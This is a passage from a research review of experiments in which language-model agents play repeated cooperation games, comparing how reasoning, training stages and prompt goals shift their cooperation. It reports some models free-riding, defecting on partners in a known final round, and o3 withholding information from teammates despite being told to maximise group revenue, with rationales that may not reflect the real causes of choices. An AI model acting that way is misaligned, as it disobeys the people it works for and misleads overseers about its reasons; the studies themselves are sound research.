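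Ten runs per condition are far too few, because two cooperation rates near 50% would have to differ by over 40 points to rule out chance. An experiment needs about 160 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of telling a 40% rate from a 60% rate, after allowing for the ten comparisons between neighbouring levels in the two snowdrift games. Two hundred would be sensible, spread over 20 different stories so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Half the runs should list the cooperative option second, since it was always Option A in Li and Shirado's two-option cooperation games. With six opponent levels, seven budgets (including none) and the two extra games, this comes to about 13,000 short decisions per model.

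Most current models would probably alternate when told their opponent's level, because three of the four that Zhang and Sarkar tested could usually find the best reply to an opponent of a stated level. It is harder to predict whether they would alternate when only given a larger reasoning budget. A model that alternates in the first case but not the second can take the extra reasoning steps but does not take them on its own.

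## What does reasoning do when AI agents meet repeatedly?

More reasoning could make agents more cooperative in a repeated game even if it makes them less cooperative in a single encounter, because an agent may work out that if it defects now, others will cooperate with it less later.

Early evidence, however, suggested that reasoning makes agents less cooperative in repeated games. In Li and Shirado's experiment, groups made up entirely of o1 agents cooperated only about 20% of the time over ten rounds. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, then found a lot of free-riding by reasoning models in a longer game, although agents in that game could punish and reward each other.

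### A public good with optional sanctions

Seven copies of one model played together for 15 rounds. Each round had three steps:

- Each agent joined one of two groups, one with sanctions and one without.
- It received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied the group's total by 1.6 and split it equally among the members.
- It received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, it could spend one token to give another member one, or spend one to take three away. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend.

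If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent that contributes all 20 of its tokens ends up 15.4 tokens worse off than if it had contributed none. In the group with sanctions, one punishment token from each of the other six would cost a free-rider 18 tokens, more than it saved by not contributing. But punishing also costs the punisher tokens, so each agent does better if the others do it.

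Repetition can make contributing worthwhile even without sanctions. If all seven agents follow Grim, giving everything is the better plan whenever the chance of another round is above 56%. The prompts didn't say how many rounds there would be, so the agents couldn't reason backward from a known last round. The experimenters also reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so an agent could respond to the group's past behavior but couldn't retaliate against a particular member.

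| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 (94%) | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 (74%) | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 (72%) | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 (69%) | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 (63%) | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 (55%) | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 (46%) | 43% | 43.7 |
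| o1-preview | 9.2 (46%) | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 (27%) | 28% | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models contributed 77% of their tokens on average, and the five reasoning set-ups contributed 48%. But o3-mini was the only model tested at different levels of reasoning effort, and it contributed more as effort rose. This evidence is weak because the researchers could afford only one game at high effort.

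Larger contributions also didn't raise o3-mini's earnings. At high effort, its agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions alone should have brought them to about 47.5. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the difference. That would take about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round.

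Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns over time. The ordinary models reached high contributions and kept them up. Contributions by o1-mini declined until they collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about half its tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini alternated between contributing and free-riding, although this last pattern rests on one game for each. These changes from round to round differ from the swings that theory predicts in snowdrift, which occur between players who reason to different depths.

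Each agent wrote a short justification for every decision, and GPT-4o sorted these into 15 types of reason. When choosing a contribution, agents in the cooperative pattern appealed to cooperation 92% of the time and almost never argued for free-riding, while o1-mini made each argument 28% of the time. Both groups also gave economic reasons, such as maximising their own payoff, in most of their justifications (86% for the cooperative agents and 92% for o1-mini).

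The two groups seem to predict different effects from contributing. In a sample from the group with sanctions, Llama predicts that a large contribution will influence how the others reward and punish. In a sample from the group without them, o1-mini notes that the others have been giving about 10, treats this as fixed, and concludes that it should give nothing. The same move-by-move reasoning makes every player from level 1 up defect. In these two samples at least, the model without built-in reasoning thought further ahead about how the other agents would react. However, the justification o1-mini wrote with its answer may not match the longer reasoning it did beforehand.

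The researchers also changed the payoffs in single test games. A multiplier of 2.5 made each token return more, but neither model gave more in response. On average, o1-mini gave only 1.4 tokens, while Llama gave 94% of its tokens, the same as before. Llama's generosity may therefore owe as much to habit as to its stated reasons.

### Reciprocity against scripted partners

Newer reasoning models look much more cooperative when they face a partner who cooperates. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2.

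A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection. An extortionist partner often exploited cooperation but cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate more. Before the game, the model was told whether its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, it received a picture of the partner's face, which could show joy, regret or anger.

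The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the newer ones were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, with reasoning set high. The averages for the older models also include people who played the same game in an earlier experiment.

| Partner | Older models and people | Newer reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Extortionist | roughly 20–28% | 17.7% |
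| Cooperative reputation | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Competitive reputation | 33.4% | 41.5% |

(The paper gives 33.4% for the older group against extortionists, but this repeats the figure for competitive reputations. The range in the table is what the other averages imply.)

Average cooperation rose only slightly, from about 49% to 54%, but the newer models distinguished more sharply between extortionists and generous partners. When the partner's reputation was good or unknown, tit-for-tat best described their play against extortionists, and constant cooperation usually best described their play against generous partners. The models may have been playing tit-for-tat in both cases, because a tit-for-tat player always cooperates with a partner who never defects.

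A partner's bad reputation made the newer models more cautious, but it didn't rule out cooperation. With generous partners who had bad reputations, Claude 4.6 usually defected at first and soon switched to cooperating, while GPT-5.2 played tit-for-tat.

De Melo and colleagues then changed the payoffs to make a harmony game, in which cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. They often copied a partner's defection or reacted to its reputation, although neither should have affected their choice. The three newer models cooperated in every round. Some of the older models' apparent reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have been imitation, which works well in that game.

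The researchers also reran the harmony game with the newer models' thinking effort set to the minimum, and the models defected only once in all those games. This result doesn't show whether reasoning effort affects cooperation in dilemmas, because a harmony game gives players no reason to defect. The researchers ran no low-effort games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a change in effort could have raised or lowered cooperation.

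Differences in training and size also weaken the comparison between generations, as does the fact that the newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did this only in separate runs. Reasoning training alone doesn't seem to be enough to pass the harmony test. De Melo and colleagues tried six open models, including two thinking versions, and none cooperated fully.

### How one bad round can last

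Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same models with and without written reasoning. Copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another and that they should maximise their total long-run payoff. In one condition, the agents reasoned in up to 500 words before each move, and in the other they gave only the move. The study also varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

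Two of the games were a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The third was a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, in which only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. The fourth was a trust game in which one player gains by defecting on a cooperator, while the other earns most when both cooperate. Averaging the seven models' results equally gives these cooperation rates, without reasoning and then with it:

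| Game | No past rounds visible | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97% / 43% | 100% / 98% | 89% / 87% |
| Public goods | 49% / 14% | 75% / 78% | 56% / 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 57% / 31% | 64% / 74% | 57% / 39% |
| Trust game | 3% / 4% | 62% / 58% | 40% / 23% |

When agents can't see earlier rounds, they are in effect playing a series of single encounters. Reasoning sharply reduces cooperation in three of the four games, much as it did in the single-encounter experiments. When agents can see the last two rounds, most of that effect disappears, and reasoning raises average cooperation in two games. With 80 rounds visible, reasoning lowers average cooperation in all four. The drop in a model's cooperation in a single encounter is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in a repeated game.

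Individual models differed widely from these averages. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, reasoning cut Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate from 100% to 7%. In the public goods game, it raised Gemma-3-12B's from zero to 53%. Across the 28 combinations of model and game, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17, raised it in four and made no difference in seven. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are trained to reason, so they may have reasoned even when asked for only a move. All seven models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

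A longer record can harm cooperation because it is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose two players each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds and otherwise cooperate. A record of the last two rounds will include a defection about 4% of the time, but a record of 80 rounds will include one about 80% of the time. An agent that searches its record for reasons to distrust its partner will usually find one in the longer record.

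Retaliation then adds more defections to the record. In one sample with two rounds of the trust game visible, Gemma switches to cooperation to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, it decides to defect because its partner keeps defecting. Similarly, in a public goods game with 20 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B decides to cooperate only after both other players have cooperated together. If all three copies follow this rule, none of them will be the first to cooperate.

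Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content was reducing cooperation in the trust game. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of joint cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone didn't cause the decline. The models' response was also sensible in one way, since a partner who has cooperated 78 times is probably worth trusting.

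In another test, an agent that could see two past rounds played the trust game with one that could see 80. The agent with the longer record cooperated less in every pairing, so forgetting earlier rounds had much the same effect as forgiving the other player. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, the agent with the short record cooperated 32% of the time and the agent with the long record 4%.

Looking ahead may counteract this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples from the public goods game in which the reasoning emphasised the long run. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which wasn't in its training data. They chose the examples by style of reasoning and ignored the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may just have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

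### The last round

Looking ahead can also tell an agent when cooperation will stop paying. The players in de Melo and colleagues' experiment knew that round 20 was the last. A player who defected there on a cooperating partner gained 2 points, and the partner had no chance to retaliate. These are the numbers of games in which each player cooperated with a generous partner in that round:

| Player | Cooperated in round 20 |
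|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 90 of 90 |
| Gemini 3 | 55 of 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude 3.5 | 351 of 351 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 257 of 351 |
| GPT-4o | 252 of 351 |
| People | 171 of 329 |

GPT-5.2 had mostly cooperated until then. The three newer models averaged 91% cooperation with generous partners over all rounds, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at least 73% of the time, even if the other two always cooperated. It played much like the level-1 player in the earlier ten-round example. The scripted partners never tried to defect a round before it did, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents would break down from the last round backward.

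GPT-5.2's last move depended on the payoffs, since it cooperated in the last round of the harmony game rather than defecting whenever a game was about to end. Claude 4.6 handled the harmony payoffs just as well but gave up the 2 points in every prisoner's dilemma with a generous partner. This more likely reflects a preference or a habit than a failure to notice the last round. Gemini 3 was in between, cooperating in 26 of 30 last rounds when the partner had a good reputation and in 9 of 30 when it had a bad one.

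Stopping cooperation in the last round can also be a mistake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If contributions total at least 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe wipes out their savings with a probability the players know. Each player's fair share is 2 per round.

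Groups of Qwen3-235B copies reached the target in only 2% of games. The agents usually paid their share for nine rounds, then almost all paid nothing in the tenth. If the other five agents pay and the risk of losing everything is 50%, an agent that pays the last 2 units keeps 20 for certain. If it doesn't pay, the group just misses the target, and the agent keeps either 22 units or nothing with equal chance, which averages 11. Qwen stopped just as often when the group needed its payment as when it didn't, so it seems to have been following the round number. Huynh and colleagues used a version without a thinking mode, so this pattern didn't come from extended reasoning.

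### Contributions that ignore the stakes

The same experiment tested whether models adapt to the size of the risk. An agent that pays its fair share in a successful group keeps 20 of its 40 units. If nobody pays, the risk is the probability that each agent loses all 40. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off on average only if the risk is above 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive risk level, from 10% to 100%. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. People adapted much more to the risk in an earlier experiment with the same rules, reaching the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, which caution can't explain, though it might explain contributing when the risk is low.

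The models didn't respond well to their partners either. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners who always gave nothing, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group. If the partners give nothing, the group can't reach the target, and if they give 4, the group will reach it without the model's help. In both cases the model should contribute nothing, but none reliably did. With partners who always gave 4, Luna came closest, contributing 4.5 units over the game, while Grok contributed about 33. The models played only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best plan was to contribute the fair share, which most models tended to do anyway.

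This matters for snowdrift, because an agent that contributes the same amount whatever it expects others to do can't swing between cooperation and defection, however far it reasons. But Huynh and colleagues didn't vary reasoning, and the versions of Grok and Qwen they used had no extended reasoning, so their results don't show whether a larger reasoning budget would help.

Some models could identify the better plan without following it. Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

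Giving the agents an explicit goal had a larger effect. With a neutrally worded prompt and no risk, Haiku contributed 18 units and Gemini 19.9. When the prompt added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, their contributions fell to 0.3 and 1.4. With the same goal but a 10% risk, both still contributed about 20 units, although contributing nothing would earn more on average. Only Luna, when given this goal, clearly responded to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

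## Is it the reasoning, or the training and the instructions?

A reasoning model usually has more training than an ordinary one, often on problems with checkable answers, as well as more time to think. That training could change how the model treats other players even when it reasons very little. Developers also change what they reward as helpful or fair from one release to the next. If o1 defects more than GPT-4o, the cause could be the reasoning it does before choosing, the training that taught it to reason, or an unrelated change OpenAI made at about the same time.

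### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. The other nine models were larger and played only scripted opponents, once in each combination.

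Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while strategic depth scores ranged only from 0.54 to 0.90. Relative to their averages, cooperation varied more than four times as much as depth, so differences in depth probably explain little of the difference in cooperation.

The depth score has at least one flaw. It combines guessing games, centipede games and a version of the 11–20 game. In this version, both players get what they ask for if their requests total 20 or less, but that rule never applies because each request must be at least 11. Under the remaining rules, the player with the lower request wins, so both players should ask for 11. Affonso instead gives 15 as the equilibrium.

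Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Judging by the published rates, the effect seems moderate, since the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, and random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Affonso also lists GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro as models without thinking, though all three reason by default. The first two were the least cooperative of the 25 models, and Gemini 3 Pro was the sixth most cooperative.

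| Developer | Smaller models, older to newer | Larger models, older to newer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, 2.5 Flash 28.5%, 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

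Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Part of OpenAI's fall comes from comparing a Mini model with a Nano model, but cooperation still fell to 6.3% among the Mini models alone. Both companies' models became better at reasoning over this period, so better reasoning alone can't explain why their cooperation moved in opposite directions. The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

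Some of the differences in cooperation between models come from their partners' behavior. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had responded to Opus's partners as it did to its own, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds instead of 37%. That would close nearly half of the gap between the two models, although partners such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a model that cooperates more.

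Affonso describes three patterns at the end of the ten-round games:

- Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in round 1 and still cooperated 56–59% of the time in round 10.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, 54% in round 9 and never in round 10.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

The first group may value cooperation for its own sake or may not apply backward induction, as Affonso acknowledges. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9. It almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected, so its 57% cooperation rate mostly reflects what its partners did. Ceasing to cooperate in the last round doesn't seem to require reasoning training, because the cooperation rate of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, dropped from 47% to 1.5%.

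The most useful comparison here is between three pairs of models, where one model in each pair uses thinking and the other doesn't. Thinking raised the depth score in all three pairs, but its effect on cooperation varied. Each cell gives the rate without thinking, then with it.

| Models compared | Overall cooperation | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
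| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% / 39.3% | 68.5% / 67.9% | 5.1% / 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% / 26.5% | 54.0% / 50.1% | 11.1% / 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 31.0% / 36.6% | 54.8% / 50.7% | 8.8% / 22.8% |

The overall changes for Claude and Gemini are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's increase probably isn't due to chance, but V3 and R1 differ in training as well as in reasoning.

### Two results for DeepSeek

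Li and Shirado found the opposite for DeepSeek. In their prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, V3 occasionally cooperated and R1 never did.

Li and Shirado asked the models for a single choice, with no earlier moves to respond to, while Affonso's models played ten rounds and saw the full history. There, R1 cooperated slightly less than V3 after a partner cooperated, and much more after a partner defected. R1's higher overall cooperation therefore came entirely from cooperating after defections, which isn't possible in a game with only one choice.

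The payoffs also differed. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a model contributed everything or nothing and got back half of its own contribution. Affonso's models could contribute any amount from 0 to 10 tokens, so a model could give a little instead of nothing. In the most generous version, models got back 0.8 of each token they contributed, so they lost less by giving.

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each matters, but together they matter a lot. DeepSeek-V3, which almost always defected in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, contributed 72% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' 15-round public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% there, but cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games. A cooperation rate from one set of games is therefore weak evidence of how cooperative a model is in general.

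### When helping costs nothing

A model might defect because helping leaves it worse off, or because it handles other agents badly in general. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the first reason. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece without paying anything or losing it. Only the agent that submitted a task earned money for it, but the prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

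A purely selfish agent would have no reason to help or to refuse, so this isn't a social dilemma. An agent that follows its instructions would always help. A simple program that asked for everything, sent everything and submitted at once completed 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. With automatic requests, the system asked for every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. With automatic replies, the system sent whatever an agent asked for, but the agents had to make the right requests. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the 204 the program completed.

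| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when they didn't have to help and badly when helping was their main job. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models were withholding information. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, since it shared readily but often failed to ask for what it needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering, and it did best of all, so reasoning doesn't in general make a model withhold help.

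The separation is less clean than it looks. With automatic requests, o3 answered 62% of requests but submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already had all the information. Reluctance to help others can't explain the missed submissions, because submitting a task earns the agent money. Perhaps so many automatic requests made o3 lose track of its own work. This might also explain why o3-mini completed far fewer tasks with automatic requests than in normal play.

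Unwillingness still seems to be part of the problem. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task was worth, o3's group completed 100 tasks instead of 34. But telling the agents step by step to request, send and submit, with no bonus, also helped, raising o3's total to 63. At least some of its failure came from not working out the obvious actions from a general goal.

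### What training changes when the reasoning format stays the same

In *COOPSHIFT*, a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same model at different stages of training and had every version write a short rationale before choosing. They tested seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model trained only to predict text, a version the developer had then fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards.

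Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see the last two or the last 40. These are average cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible:

| Game | Base model | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
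| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, much as in snowdrift, only one player needs to volunteer, and each would rather someone else did. The assurance game resembles a stag hunt. Most of the drop in these five games came from the example answers, before any training on rewards. In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, trained models made higher claims than base models.

Training also made the models react more to a long record. Showing them 40 rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after the last training stage.

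Some of the cooperation that models lose in training may never have been a response to the game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that training turns generous models selfish. The base version of SmolLM2 cooperated at least 99% of the time in all five games in the table, yet its claims in the traveler's dilemma were close to the minimum. That looks more like a habit of picking a certain position in the list of options than a wish to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base models' average cooperation rate stayed near 54% whether a donation was worth a little or a lot to the other players. In the public goods game, the trained models gave less as giving became more expensive, while the base models barely changed how much they gave.

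Training on mathematics is the closest thing in the study to the training that produces reasoning models, and its effect differed between two model families. In the public goods game, it cut DeepSeekMath's contributions from about 36% to 4%. In Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade family, average cooperation in the five games was 53% before training on mathematics, 54% after it, and 53% after further training on code. So reasoning training can come with a steep fall in cooperation, but doesn't always. DeepSeekMath's fall may be an indirect effect of the training, which may have changed how the model reasoned in its rationales.

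### What the prompt asks for

Several of these experiments told the models what to aim for, which changes what a defection means.

| Goal in the prompt | Examples | What a defection in a single dilemma could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | Kundu and colleagues | The model did what the user asked |
| None stated | Li and Shirado | The model supplied a selfish goal, or guessed that the user wanted one |
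| Maximise the group's points | None of the single games described so far | The model ignored the instruction or failed to carry it out |

A model that defects after a user tells it to maximise its own points is following its user's instructions, much as a lawyer who bargains hard for a client is doing her job. Its choice shows that it understood the payoffs and obeyed, but not what it would do if the user had asked for a fair outcome or hadn't mentioned a goal. A stronger reasoner may defect more often under this instruction only because it makes fewer mistakes in following it.

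A single sentence in the prompt can make a large difference. When Huynh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own payoff mattered, its contributions in the game without risk fell almost to zero. They changed only the prompt, so more reasoning can't explain the drop.

Following instructions is a weaker explanation for defection in a repeated game, where cooperating can be the best way to earn points. Liu and colleagues told the models to maximise their long-run payoff and gave a 99% chance of another round. In their prisoner's dilemma, a donation gave the other two players combined between 1.1 and 2.4 times what the donor gave up. If those two follow Grim, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever, donating is the better plan whenever the chance of another round is above one divided by that multiple. That threshold is at most 91%, so a selfish player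 could have cooperated at every payoff tested, yet after the last stage of training the models donated only 10% of the time. But once the others are defecting, defecting is also a best response. Self-interest is consistent with both equilibria, so the instruction to maximise payoff doesn't explain why the group ended up in the worse one.

Instructions about the future increased cooperation in one game but not in another. Liu and colleagues gave models the same invented histories and told them either that the current round was the last, or that another round was 99% likely and they should maximise long-run points. Models told to expect another round showed more restraint in the shared-resource game (59%, compared with 44%), but contributions in the public goods game were about 73% under both instructions.

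If reasoning mainly helps a model pursue its stated goal, more reasoning should lower cooperation in a single dilemma when the model is told to maximize its own score, and raise cooperation when it is told to maximize the group's. If reasoning makes models more selfish, it should lower cooperation under both goals. An experiment could tell these explanations apart by testing each goal at several reasoning budgets, but none of the studies described so far did this.

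### Comparisons that isolate reasoning

To measure the effect of reasoning alone, a researcher must change the reasoning budget while keeping the weights (a model's trained parameters) and the prompt the same. Most comparisons so far also change something else.

| Comparison | Same weights? | Same prompt? | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1, or DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | No | Yes | Training and reasoning combined |
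| GPT-4o with one to 15 required steps | Yes | No | The effect of asking for a longer list |
| One model with thinking switched off and on | Yes | Nearly | Mostly reasoning |
| Training stages in *COOPSHIFT* | No | Yes | Mostly training |
| One model's thinking stopped at several limits | Yes | Yes | Reasoning alone |

Turning thinking on could change a model's habits as well as how much it reasons, because developers may train the model on different examples for thinking on and thinking off. Leaving thinking on and stopping it at different limits avoids this problem, because the model stays in the same mode.

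Comparisons that turn thinking on and off in the same model are still the best evidence available, and in some of them thinking changed very little. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by only four points in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, and it changed cooperation by two points or less for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's repeated games. Other models changed much more, even though their weights stayed the same. In *The Memory Curse*, asking for written reasoning cut average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by more than half when the agents couldn't see earlier rounds, although that request also changed the prompt. A large decline can therefore occur within a single model, but it doesn't occur in every model. The most likely explanation is that training determines which considerations a model raises when it reasons and how much importance it gives them.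 If so, reasoning has no single effect that can be separated from training.

### Whether the written reasons caused the choice

A model's written reasoning may indicate why it defected. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 "private thoughts" that their agents wrote during the game for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3 wrote about bargaining chips even though the game didn't require bargaining. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence of deliberate strategy, but acknowledge that a model's written reasons may justify its choice rather than cause it.

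That caution is justified. With automatic requests, o3-mini's group did almost as badly as o3's, yet only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained these phrases, so someone who relied on the thoughts would have missed its problem. The thoughts were also part of the agent's reply, separate from any hidden reasoning that o3 did beforehand. The sample reply in the prompt lists the actions first and the thoughts after them. A model that copied this format wrote its actions before explaining them, so the explanation couldn't have caused them. It could have influenced later rounds, because the agents could reread their earlier thoughts.

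Reasoning that comes before the choice is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. If a model defects only when its thinking is switched on, something about the thinking mode matters, but not necessarily the argument the model wrote. A researcher could test this by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. One version might remove the comparison of the model's own payoffs, another might add the group's total, and a third might replace the argument with irrelevant text of the same length. If cooperation changed with the argument, that would suggest the written reasons affected the choice. If it fell just as far with the irrelevant text, the cause would be something else about the thinking mode.

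## When does deeper reasoning support cooperation?

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player who cares only about her own points should defect, and thinking longer won't change that. But if the rules change so that cooperating is her best response, the same selfish reasoning should lead her to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models under several such changes.

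They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model played with every combination of partners, including copies of itself, and the prompt told it to maximise its own total points. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects
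- a three-player public goods game in which each player has 1 point to keep or contribute, and each contributed point returns half a point to every player
- a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5 and a bonus or penalty of 2
- a trust game in which an investor can entrust an extra $4 to a partner, who quadruples the money and then either shares it or keeps it

Under the plain rules, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

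Tewolde and colleagues stress that models without reasoning defected too, whereas earlier studies had linked defection mainly to reasoning models. However, Qwen wrote out its steps before answering, so only one version of Gemini answered without reasoning. The instruction to maximise points may also have encouraged defection. Li and Shirado, whose prompt stated no goal, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas when it answered without reasoning. The two studies used different models and prompts, so either could explain the difference.

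### Four changes to the rules

Deeper reasoning can support cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly. After each round, they have an 80% chance of meeting again, and they see the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point now but can lose 1 point in each later round, and four more rounds follow on average.

In a reputation game, a player meets a new partner each round and sees what that partner did recently. In a fuller version, she also sees how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on. The extra detail should help her tell a free-rider from someone who defected only to punish one. Under one rule that uses this detail, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting on someone who still has it.

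**Mediation.** Players may delegate their decision to a mediator, a program with a published plan. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

**Contracts.** Players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose both sign a contract that makes each of them pay 2 points to the other if the other cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma then gives "you" these payoffs:

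| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 2 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 1 |

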